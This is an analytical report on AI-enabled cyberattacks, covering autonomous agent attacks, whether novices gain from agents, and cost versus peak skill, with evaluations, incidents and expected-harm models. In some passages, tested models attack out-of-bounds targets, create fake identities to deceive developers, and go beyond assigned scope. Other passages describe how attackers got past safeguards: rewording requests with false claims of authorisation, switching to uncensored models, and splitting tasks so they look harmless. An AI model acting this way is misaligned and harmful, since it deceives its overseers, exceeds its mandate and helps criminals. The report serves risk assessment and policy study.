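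The two risks share only the agent's ability to succeed at an attack, and their remedies differ too. Refusals, account bans and arrests can reduce attacks by criminals, but an unwanted attack has no criminal to ban or arrest. Developers have to use training to make agents less likely to attempt such attacks, and better isolation and monitoring to stop them if they do. These measures would do little against a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

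Whether a model will attempt an attack needs its own test. AISI gave models a security test in a fully simulated world and recorded whether they attacked out-of-bounds targets. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, sometimes creating fake identities to deceive developers or posting comments from fake accounts. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the results show what the model attempts, but not how often an attack would get past those filters.

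The wording of the instructions makes some incidents hard to judge. AISI also had an incident, during 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. It had asked the agents to break into three connected environments, and some of them went further. In Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Bruce Schneier says that the AI clearly went beyond the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". An agent that ignores a clear boundary is more worrying than one that was never given a boundary, although the harm to the victim may be the same.

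All these agents were also taking part in hacking tests, where people had told them to attack something, and they attacked the wrong thing or too much. So the incidents are weaker evidence that an agent doing a company's bookkeeping would start breaking into computers.

### What a report of autonomy should state

Testers should count the human interventions in an attack and state what each one changed and what the agent did without it. A figure such as "80–90% automated" doesn't show how much the interventions mattered, because one correction at the right moment can decide whether an attack succeeds. Testers should also report what access the agent had at the start. On Zero Energy, the set-up error gave the agents access they would otherwise have had to gain themselves.

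A report on autonomous attacks should give the number of attempts as well as successes, and explain any attempts it leaves out. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra's score is 11 of 11 because one run was cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem and not counted. Excluding that run is fair, but excluding runs in which the agent crashed its own tools would not be. The number of attempts is usually unknown for real attacks, which makes capability hard to judge, because an agent that broke into 10 of 20 companies is far more capable than one that broke into 10 of 10,000.

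Reports should include failed attempts in the cost and give figures for a typical run. If an attempt costs $100 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $333. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post reported only that the model took "just over five hours", so readers could mistake its best time for its usual one. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429 per success. Reports should also state the token limit and describe the harness, since either could have limited the agent's performance.

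Readers need to know which defences were running, which ones the testers turned off, and whether anyone would have responded to an alarm. If possible, testers should also count the alarms the agent set off. An agent that took over a network without setting off any alarms would get the same score on an undefended range as one that set off 200, but a security team would probably stop the second agent early.

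A report should also describe how the agent dealt with its mistakes. Irregular records errors such as losing track of the situation, choosing the wrong branch of an attack, following a plan into a dead end and failing to fix a problem. A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent whose commands all happened to work from one that made ten mistakes, noticed them and found a way round each. The second agent is more likely to succeed on a real network, where passwords change, machines go offline and a defender may remove its access halfway through.

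## Whether an unskilled person with an agent is a capable attacker

If an agent can carry out an attack by itself, its user may not need any skill. Evidence of autonomous operation would then also be evidence that novices can attack. This is the best argument for merging the two claims, and it goes like this:

1. The agent completes the technical work without expert guidance.
2. A novice can install the agent, instruct it and restart it when it stops.
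3. Safeguards don't stop that novice.
4. The novice can do the rest of the job, from choosing a victim to getting paid unnoticed.
5. So novices can carry out attacks.

Agents can now do the technical work on undefended practice targets, and at least one apparently unskilled person has used them to break into real companies. There is much less evidence that unskilled people with agents can make money from an attack or avoid getting caught.

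All four premises must hold for the same person and the same target. If each held independently for 80% of novices, only 41% of them could carry out the attack. If the first three each held for 90% but only 10% could manage the non-technical work, 7% could carry it out.

### RAND's test of agents

The main evidence that agents can do the technical work comes from a follow-up to the RAND trial. In the original trial, nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, even with a chatbot's help. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. People stepped in only to get around processes that had hung.

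Restarting a process counts as an intervention, so not all of these runs were strictly autonomous. But a restart takes much less skill than correcting a failed exploit. The result is strong evidence that an agent could do the technical work in these challenges without expert guidance.

The times and costs may be slightly lower than the agent would need from a fresh start. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target, and the totals may include that run. RAND points out that real attackers could benefit in the same way if a victim hadn't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

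The follow-up's title claims that agents put offensive cyber "within reach of novices". But RAND's summary says the researchers did the retest and mentions no novice participants, so the claim about novices is an inference from how little the prompts contained.

The inference that an unskilled person with an agent is a capable attacker is fairly strong for people who can install and run the software. The retest also has a baseline that most agent tests lack, since almost nobody in the earlier trial could complete the harder attack chains without AI. If novices with agents could complete them even half the time, nearly all of that success would be novice uplift.

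The inference is weaker for complete beginners. The researchers had already run a trial with these challenges, so they knew that each had a solution and what it looked like. A novice might interrupt a slow scan that was working, believe a false report of success, or misdirect the agent with a suggestion. RAND limits its claim to users who can install Claude Code, and accepts that some non-technical people may find this daunting, though a chatbot can help them.

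The targets also had no active defenders, and RAND recommends including them in future tests. Its conclusion about the real world mostly concerns unpatched systems, which have known flaws that their owners haven't fixed. RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many of these systems "very soon, if not now".

### Directing the agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. This is the largest dataset on how beginners manage with agents, but it is not about hacking. A model rated the user's expertise in each session's task and judged whether the session succeeded, based on the transcript.

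| Outcome | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Verified success requires hard evidence, such as code that passes its tests. Novices may produce less of this evidence even when they get what they wanted, so the first row could exaggerate the difference. The model also rated skill and success from the same transcript, so it may have rated some people as novices partly because their sessions went badly. Still, the figures suggest that a novice with an agent often makes some progress but is more likely to give up when something goes wrong.

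Knowing how to program made less difference than understanding the task, which for an attacker means knowing about hacking. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

Hacking contests also provide evidence that skill matters, since novices wrote poorer prompts and weaker teams got less out of agents. Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, collected logs that real attackers had left on computers where they ran AI tools, and concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much they can achieve with AI.

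One of the attackers understood little about programming but got a model to write tools for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic until it stops working. The attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs but couldn't make the repairs the tools kept needing. Skilled operators, by contrast, had built a framework called Hephaestus that could go from reconnaissance to lasting access unattended. Talos found signs that they had used it in a series of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia.

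A case from June 2026 is harder to reconcile with Talos's conclusion. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes what researchers at OALABS, a security research group, found in more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker mostly gave Claude vague orders such as "recon this". The agent looked for exposed services, wrote and ran exploits, and collected data and passwords. The logs showed break-ins at 14 or more companies.

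This is the best evidence that an unskilled person can direct an agent against real targets, but the researchers had to infer his skill from his prompts and mistakes, and experts also give short orders to an agent they trust. He was running a software developer's stolen copy of Claude Code on somebody else's server, and he had other stolen copies in storage. So either he could already break into some computers or he could get stolen access from someone who could. The number of break-ins also doesn't show how often the agent failed.

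The two sets of logs are compatible if agents can handle easy targets by themselves but still need a knowledgeable user when something breaks. More reliable agents would then narrow the gap between novices and experts, at least on easy targets.

### Getting past the safeguards

Safeguards did little to stop the attacker in the OALABS case. Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recorded one. He got around most of them without technical skill by rewording his requests, usually to claim falsely that the work was authorised.

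Talos also found that safeguards provided little protection. One attacker switched from a model that kept refusing to an uncensored one, which did the work. In the denial-of-service case, the model began refusing only after it had supplied the basic tools. Its refusals still made repairs harder, because the attacker had to keep persuading it to continue. Such refusals should hinder novices more than experts, who can do the refused step by hand.

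A safeguard can also work in one setting and fail in another. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) published tests of 18 American and Chinese models in August. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cyber work carried out the same task. A refusal in a single test is therefore weak evidence that a novice would be stuck.

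Limits on access may work better than refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all failed. Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects, but the failed attempts suggest that access limits can keep some attackers away from the best models.

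A novice may not need the best models, though. RAND's agent used commercially available models, and they were enough for every challenge in the trial. Companies can also ban accounts after they notice an attack, but bans are less effective against someone with a supply of stolen accounts.

### Choosing a victim and getting paid

The OALABS attacker broke into many companies, but nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. Claude wrote a report on each successful break-in, with a dollar estimate of what the stolen data might be worth. The agents raised most of their objections when he asked how to turn the data into money, but they eventually gave him a list of options that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. He would still have had to carry one of these out, for instance by persuading a company to pay and collecting the payment without revealing his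 identity.

He wasn't good at hiding. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name and location, and later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The owner of the server he was using noticed the intrusion and copied his whole working directory, including the agents' logs.

Cases like this become public because the attacker was careless, so more careful beginners may have been paid without anyone noticing. The case does show that an agent can be good at breaking in while its user makes elementary mistakes in the rest of the attack.

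How much the non-technical work matters depends on the crime. The ransomware group attacking the accountancy firm has to negotiate with the owner, but somebody who secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency doesn't, and somebody who only wants to cause damage doesn't need to get paid at all. Talos describes a mining operator who got into machines by trying default and weak passwords, had up to 582 of them mining at once and received payments. A novice might manage to get paid this way, but the case isn't evidence of novice uplift, because the operator had intermediate skills and Talos couldn't directly connect AI to the mining tools.

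A novice could also sell a professional group access to a victim's network. The novice would then have completed only part of an attack, but there might still be an additional victim.

Anthropic takes a stronger view in its September 2026 report, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases in the report don't show that this is true of beginners. One person used stolen AI access to attack European political organisations and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, but they also built a custom scanner and used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but they were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company.

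Some of the attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for extortion. People generally still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. The cases are better evidence that a few capable people can do the work of a large team than that an unskilled person with an agent is a capable attacker.

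### When somebody else builds the harness

Anthropic's researchers argue that the harness an attacker builds is becoming a better sign of danger than the techniques the attacker uses. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the detailed version of the company's study of 832 banned accounts. The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model could contribute to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

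The attackers' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and so accounted for about 8% of the variation in it. The number of techniques they used was an equally poor guide to risk. The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers did, and several low-risk accounts used more.

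The group stood out because of its harness, which connected Claude Code to a set of hacking tools. Anthropic calls this kind of harness a "more durable differentiator" because the riskier techniques are spreading to other attackers.

The analysis doesn't show that novices succeed as often as experts, because the risk score doesn't measure success rates. Claude also graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and tool use, and errors in those grades would weaken the correlation. The researchers had no standard category for recording how an attacker had orchestrated the AI, so their argument about harnesses relies heavily on one state-sponsored group, which was not a novice.

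Other tests do show that a harness can matter a great deal. In an older experiment that Anthropic describes, researchers tried six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. No model completed a multi-stage attack on any of them without a toolkit called Incalmo. With it, models succeeded on nine of the ten, although the researchers had built some of the tools specifically for these scenarios. The Next Web reports that a cheap harness erased the ranking between models in Booz Allen's tests.

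Building a good harness takes skill, but an unskilled person can download one. Anthropic says that free frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of what the espionage group built. Talos expects private frameworks to multiply too, because people can build them with AI and have agents improve them by analysing their own logs. The expert's guidance would then come with the software, as it did with the Blackhole exploit kit.

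A shared harness therefore makes it much more plausible that a novice could handle the technical part of an attack. It can also include ways around safeguards. Hephaestus split its work into small tasks that looked harmless, and Talos found little to no sign that models had refused them. But to extort a victim, the novice would still have to negotiate the ransom and launder the payment, unless the harness's seller offers those services too.

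Novices would also have to work out which harnesses to trust. Anthropic describes criminals who distributed fake versions of Claude Code and other popular AI tools. The fakes stole the passwords and AI accounts of anyone who installed them. A beginner looking for a hacking agent would be an easy victim.

### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have published a trial of novices with agents on a defended network since RAND's retest. The closest study, by Schachner and Wachter, followed one beginner through a set of puzzles. A better experiment would recruit people who can't program and have never hacked, check this with a test, and randomly divide them into three groups. One would get the internet and existing tools, another would also get an ordinary agent, and the last would get a ready-made attack harness.

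To see how much the person matters, researchers could also give the same agent to experts and run it alone with a fixed prompt. If novices did as well as experts, hacking skill would no longer make much difference on that kind of target. If novices did worse than the agent alone, their involvement would be making it less effective.

The targets would be several fictional companies on a cyber range, with a security team that didn't know which group an intruder came from. Participants would choose a company to attack, negotiate with an actor playing its owner, and try to collect play money while investigators tried to identify them. Researchers would run the experiment with safeguards on and off, and record where each attempt failed to see whether novices mostly failed at hacking the company, getting past the agent's refusals or collecting the ransom.

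A trial comparing novices with and without an agent would be expensive. If 5% of novices completed the whole attack without an agent and 25% completed it with one, researchers would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 5%, they would need about 280 in each group. Results would also depend on the defenders' skill, so both groups would have to face the same team.

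RAND could test part of the argument much more cheaply by repeating its follow-up with novices typing the prompts. Model fees were less than $20 a person, so 40 novices would cost under $800. The results would show whether novices could direct an agent through the technical work, but not whether they could get past a security team or collect a ransom.

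## Whether attack cost and scale matter more than peak skill

An agent solved all of RAND's challenges for less than $20 in model fees. Some researchers think a price like this is a better guide to future harm than the difficulty of the challenges. They argue that most harm comes from ordinary attacks, and that attackers would carry out many more of them if each took less labour. This is probably right about attacks on poorly defended organisations, but it is less convincing about rare attacks such as the worst computer worms, which hardly anyone has had the skill to make.

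### Four numbers that determine harm

The expected harm from one kind of attacker in a year is:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This is true by definition. The total is the sum of the results for each kind of attacker. Averaging across kinds first can give the wrong answer, because skilled attackers may both succeed more often and do more damage each time.

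Novice uplift raises novices' chance of success, and it may also increase the number of attackers by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up. Expert acceleration lets experts make more attempts because each one takes fewer hours. They could instead spend the saved time choosing richer victims or preparing more carefully, which would increase the damage or the chance of success. Autonomous operation lets attackers make far more attempts than they would have time to carry out themselves, but the chance of success may fall if no expert corrects the agent's mistakes.

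An increase in peak skill matters when it makes a new kind of target possible. If nobody can break into a well-defended bank, no number of attempts will cause harm. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts makes harm possible. But if 100 attempts cost more than the bank's data would sell for, a criminal still has no financial reason to try.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 skilled groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. AI could add to it in several ways:

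| Change | Calculation | Harm added |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices start attacking | 1,000 × 5 × 0.5% × $0.2 million | $5 million |
| The skilled groups make twice as many attempts | 100 × 10 more × 5% × $1 million | $50 million |
| The groups use agents to make ten times as many attempts, and 2% succeed | 100 × 100 × 2% × $1 million = $200 million, in place of $50 million | $150 million |
| A 1% chance of one very skilled attack that does $10 billion of damage | 1% × $10 billion | $100 million |

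The novices add 5,000 attempts to the skilled groups' 1,000, so the number of attempted attacks rises sixfold, but total harm rises by only 10%.

Small changes to these assumptions would change the order. Automation adds the most harm in the table, but at a success rate of 1% it would add only $50 million, half as much as the rare attack, and at 0.5% it would add nothing. If the chance of the rare attack were 2%, it would add $200 million and come first. The novices would need a larger change. They would also add $200 million if there were 10,000 of them and 2% of their attempts succeeded.

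### Estimates for nine kinds of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the same four numbers for nine scenarios. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Those in between are data theft, the sale of access to victims' networks, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

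For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the yearly harm without useful AI, based on past incidents and a security expert's advice. They divided the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, such as getting in and moving between machines, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every one. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances for each tactic, given success at the one before, so small improvements compound. If an attack has six tactics and AI raises the chance of each from 70% to 80%, the chance of completing the attack more than doubles, from 12% to 26%.

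They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The tasks came from Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Nine security experts made the estimates for ransomware against small companies. Each gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then revised their estimates after discussing them with the others.

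That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. They then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges to see how uncertain the total was.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in amateur phishing. The researchers had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help, which weakens this evidence. The number of successful ransomware attacks rose a lot against small companies but only modestly against large ones.

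Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Claude suggested in its explanations that AI tools would hinder or mislead these attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, leaving out some of the small chance of very large losses. That omission lowers expected harm even if AI makes no difference to a typical attack.

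None of the four numbers was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. (The researchers compared contributions on a logarithmic scale. If the number of attackers doubled and the chance of success quadrupled, the chance of success would get two thirds of the credit for the eightfold rise.) This is some evidence against the argument from cost, since cheaper labour should mainly lead to more attempts. In its explanations, Claude mentioned the greater risk of arrest and the infrastructure that extra attempts would need. Both reasons are sensible, but the result comes from a language model's guesses, not counts of real attacks.

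In the scenario where both made estimates, the human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

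The estimates also can't show whether cost or peak skill better predicts harm, because the researchers described each AI system only by the hardest benchmark task it could solve. If two systems could solve the same hardest task, one for $1 and the other for $1,000, the method would predict the same harm from both.

### Why cheap attacks could do most of the harm

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the urgent problem is AI making existing attack methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. It cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025 than in 2024, and notes that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. Some of that rise could come from established attackers starting to use AI rather than from additional attacks.

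CSIS also reports that 82% of detected intrusions in 2025 involved no malware. Weaknesses in how organisations manage logins and accounts played a significant part in almost 90% of investigations by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

These figures count attacks, not damage, so they don't establish that ordinary attacks do most of the harm. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If that is a yearly figure and even roughly right, ordinary crime does far more harm in a typical year than any single attack has done. The costliest attack so far was plausibly NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that it caused about $10 billion of damage.

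The argument also depends on a shortage of labour limiting the number of attacks. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that there are far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies. They call these companies "trailing-edge organizations", which use old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password.

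Well-known companies can be just as lax. In 2017 the American credit-reporting company Equifax went five months without installing an update that fixed a flaw in one old web application. Attackers used the flaw to steal records on about 148 million people, and Equifax didn't notice them for 76 days. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and an accurate list of the company's systems, but Equifax hadn't put either in place.

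The labour required also seems to limit states' use of cyberattacks. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from another American think tank, estimates that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. It gives this as a reason cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, since armies can't easily have an attack ready when they need it.

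The evidence about companies is indirect. Some may be easy to break into but not worth the trouble, and Murphy and Stone accept that fear of arrest deters some attackers. Still, cheaper labour would make more companies worth attacking. Suppose an attack on the accountancy firm takes $5,000 worth of work and has a 5% chance of bringing in $50,000. The expected return is only $2,500, so a criminal who only wants money leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes worth trying, even though the firm is still small and no easier to break into.

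There is reasonable evidence that AI makes this kind of labour cheaper. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, cite METR's finding that AI cost about one thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could do. In one example, AI fixed a software library for less than $2, while the same job took a skilled person over two hours. These tasks were not attacks, and speeding up one stage of an attack saves little if the others stay slow. But CSIS describes an operator who used Claude Code and ChatGPT at several stages to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. AI helped refine exploits and automated reconnaissance of hundreds of servers, while the operator directed every stage.

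That operator was already capable, which fits CrowdStrike's view that moderately resourced groups will benefit most from AI. Such groups know enough to spot the AI's mistakes but have lacked the staff to run many operations at once. If CrowdStrike is right, AI will mainly increase the number of attempts by people who already succeed fairly often. In the invented example, those extra attempts added ten times as much harm as the novices did.

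CSIS goes too far in calling autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". The ARTEX intrusions and the break-in at Hugging Face, which it doesn't discuss, make that description look out of date. But more autonomy would strengthen its point about cost, because attackers would pay for less human supervision.

### Measuring cost instead of difficulty

If cost limits attacks, testers should measure it. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. For example, finding a previously unknown flaw can take an expert months. If AI did part of that work, attackers with smaller budgets could afford to find such flaws.

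Their method borrows from how economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a basket of goods. Their basket contains typical attacks, chosen for how common and severe they are and how much AI could help with them. For each attack, they use records of past breaches and experts' estimates to find the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and knowledge. Testers then measure how much AI reduces those demands and combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

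In a simple version of the score, phishing might make up 60% of the basket, ransomware 30% and espionage 10%. If a model made phishing 50% cheaper, ransomware 40% cheaper and espionage 10% cheaper, the whole basket would become 43% cheaper. The result depends heavily on the weights. If espionage made up 60% of the basket and phishing only 10%, the same model would make the basket 23% cheaper. If the weights were based on how often attacks happen, a rare but disastrous attack would barely affect the score.

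Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more broadly that a capability test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but the risk also depends on how often attackers would use that ability and how much damage they would do with it. They expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, is easy to use and doesn't make them easier to detect.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing. Researchers had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Attackers apparently depended more on free web addresses than on help with writing. Lukošiūtė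 and Swanda accept that criminals may just have been slow to adopt AI.

More recent evidence suggests that AI does improve phishing emails. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. Thefts may not rise as much, since the attacker still has to use whatever the victim gives away.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tried their approach on AI chatbots. They wrote 100 questions that an attacker might plausibly ask, such as how to search a computer for passwords, and put them to three leading models of the time. The models answered at least 90% of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about half correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a third.

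Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as moderate despite these scores, because the chatbots only modestly sped up known methods and users still needed technical knowledge. That rating is probably too low for 2026, now that agents do much of the work themselves. The example still shows that estimating risk from a score requires knowing who would use the model and what they would save.

### Limits on the number of attacks

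Cheaper attacks don't automatically lead to many more successful ones. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives several reasons. Attackers run out of good targets, so each extra attempt tends to bring in less. Automating one step also moves the bottleneck to another. A ransomware group that can break into ten times as many companies may not have enough people to negotiate ten times as many ransoms, or a way to launder that much money.

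Each attempt also gives defenders a chance to learn. One expert told the institute that when a cheap new exploit appears, ransomware groups all start using it immediately, and within a couple of weeks they have "used up" the vulnerable victims.

Working faster may not bring attackers more successes if defenders block an exploit once they detect it. Suppose each attempt with a new exploit has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of alerting defenders everywhere, who then block it. Attackers can expect about 100 attempts before defenders block the exploit, and so about five successes. If AI lets them work ten times as fast, they still get about five, but sooner. If AI halves the chance of alerting defenders, they get about ten. The Golden Gate Institute similarly expects AI to have more impact when it improves the quality of attacks than when it only increases the quantity.

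Automation might even make attacks easier to detect. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* warns that AI may use generic tools or heavy-handed tactics that defenders can easily spot. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra also suggest this, since the model was much better than its predecessor at exploiting vulnerabilities but hardly any better at evasion.

Some attackers also hold back because they fear retaliation. The Golden Gate Institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital. A gang like that may not want to attack as many organisations as it could.

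The poor defences that Murphy and Stone describe weaken several of these limits. Defenders can't block an exploit everywhere if many companies take months to install the update. Attackers can also spread their attempts across organisations that don't share information, so a warning in one place doesn't help the next victim. Companies tend to increase their security spending sharply after a successful attack, too late to prevent it.

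Fear of arrest may weaken too. Investigators often identify attackers from habits such as reusing code or working at particular hours, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to hide many of these clues. The difficulty of getting paid limits crime for profit, but it doesn't protect victims from someone who steals or destroys their data before discovering that nobody will pay.

Defenders can also use AI, for instance to find flaws in software before releasing it, but the cost of the best AI may favour attackers. CNAS points out that the most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power to run, so organisations may not be able to afford to use it on everything they have to protect. If a thorough check costs $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems would pay $5 million, while an attacker could check the ten most promising ones for $10,000.

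These limits make it unlikely that attacks costing a tenth as much would do ten times the harm. The limits are weakest where defenders respond slowly, so poorly defended organisations would probably still see a large increase in harm.

### Rare attacks that need exceptional skill

A more serious objection is that a few very skilled attacks could do as much harm as thousands of ordinary ones. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the research organisation GovAI, studied this possibility for worms that destroy or encrypt data. Besides NotPetya, the main example is WannaCry, which also spread in 2017 and caused about $1 billion of damage by their estimate. (Murphy and Stone put it at more than $4 billion, so even the damage from past attacks is uncertain.)

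Both worms could have done much more harm. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

The hardest part of making such a worm is developing what they call an "elite exploit", which spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control of a machine, and works on widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya used leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. A model that could cheaply do everything except write the exploit would add little to this danger, so peak skill matters a great deal here.

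To estimate the risk, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months. The default assumption was that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A separate calculation, based on how capable and willing attackers were and how much damage they could do, put the increase in expected damage from the first major worm alone at roughly $1–10 billion a year.

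The typical expert in the survey expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the typical forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already reach this level.

Past losses are a poor guide to rare attacks. In the invented example, the $10 billion attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, so there is about a 90% chance that it won't happen in a given decade. All of that decade's losses would then come from ordinary attacks, even though the rare attack adds twice as much expected harm as the skilled groups' original attacks.

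But the survey doesn't establish that worms would do more harm than cheaper ordinary attacks. If ordinary cybercrime costs $200 billion a year, a 5% increase adds $10 billion, the top of the range in the separate calculation, and a 25% increase adds $50 billion. Both sides of this comparison are so uncertain that either could easily be larger.

The survey question also tested more than peak skill, because it limited the labour involved. A quarter of moderately skilled hackers have to succeed within three months, so a model that wrote one elite exploit with help from a brilliant team and a huge budget wouldn't meet the condition.

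Another extreme case gives more support to the argument from scale. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion of damage, an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

GovAI found that attackers are limited mainly by their capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, not by any single technical skill. Hundreds of reliable agents might remove that limit, but an agent that could solve one extremely hard task wouldn't.

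Even so, cheaper labour might not make this attack much more likely. The most capable states may already be able to carry it out, and outside a war the risk of US retaliation gives them a strong reason not to. In the harm identity, AI could raise their chance of success while the number of attempts stayed close to zero.

### When a hard skill becomes cheap

Peak skill can also give early warning of cheap attacks, because difficult techniques sometimes spread quickly. The NSA's exploits leaked in April 2017, and attackers used them in WannaCry that May and NotPetya that June. The Blackhole kit let people rent exploits that they couldn't have written. With AI, the lag could also be short, because a task that only the best closed model can do today may be possible for a free open-weight model some months later.

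Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that it makes sense to test for many abilities if nobody can reliably predict which will become dangerous. They agree that predictions of risk will miss things, but reply that researchers have limited time and must choose what to work on.

Since 2013, researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an AI system misreads them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical methods in these papers to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a vision system usually did something simpler, such as wearing a mask. An advanced technique may never become common if attackers can get what they want more easily.

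WannaCry shows that skill and ordinary weaknesses can matter in the same attack. The NSA's exploit made the worm possible, but the worm spread so far only because many organisations hadn't installed an update that Microsoft had released about two months earlier. Computers with the update were immune.

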